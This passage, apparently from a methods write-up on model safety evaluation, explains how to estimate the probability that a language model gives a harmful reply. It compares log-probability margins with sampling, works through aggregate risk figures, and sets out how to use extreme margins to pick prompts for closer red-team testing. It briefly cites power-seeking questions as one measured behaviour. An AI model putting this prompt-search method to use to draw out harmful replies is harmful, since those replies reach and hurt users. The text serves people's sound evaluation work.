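The elicitation probability is the total probability of all replies that show the behaviour, whereas a margin covers only one wording of it, as in the refusal tests. The behaviour could therefore have almost any probability, whatever the size of the margin.

The log-probability of the harmful candidate alone gives a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour, because the behaviour must be at least as probable as one example of it. For a long reply, this limit is too low to be useful. At −150 nats, for example, it is about 10⁻⁶⁵. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed sentences they scored have the same problem. To check the method on the behaviour itself, they sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the key word. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, with an average error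 of 0.17 orders of magnitude, though only for sets of at most 10,000 prompts.

Developers also need probabilities to work out the total risk, because they can't calculate it from margins. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, there will be one such reply on average and a 63% chance of at least one.

The exception is a question whose permitted answers take up nearly all the candidate mass, such as the two-option questions about seeking power. In these questions, the behaviour is the choice of a letter, and the two-way probability calculated from the margin is the elicitation probability.

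### Using extremes to choose prompts

Scoring two fixed replies takes far less compute than generating and judging hundreds, so a researcher can use the extreme margins to decide which of 10,000 prompts to test more thoroughly. The prompts with the lowest margins are those where the harmful reply is unusually likely relative to the other reply, and they are worth testing by generation once the researcher has ruled out faulty pairs. A few prompts with the highest margins are worth testing too. If the model misbehaves on those as well, the two fixed replies probably represent the behaviour poorly.

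The researcher should also test some random prompts. Suppose 30 of the 50 prompts with the lowest margins produce a harmful reply, and so does one of 100 drawn at random from the other 9,950. The margin has clearly helped the search. The failure rate over the whole set is about (30 + 0.01 × 9,950)/10,000, or 1.3%, far below the 60% among the lowest 50 and the 21% that comes from pooling the two groups. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on a single harmful reply in the random group. If the lowest 50 had failed no more often than the random ones, the researcher would have no reason to keep selecting by margin.

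If 100 sampled replies to a selected prompt are all harmless, the true probability of a harmful one could still be as high as 3%. Rewording the prompt can change that probability a lot, so it makes sense to test several versions of it before moving on.
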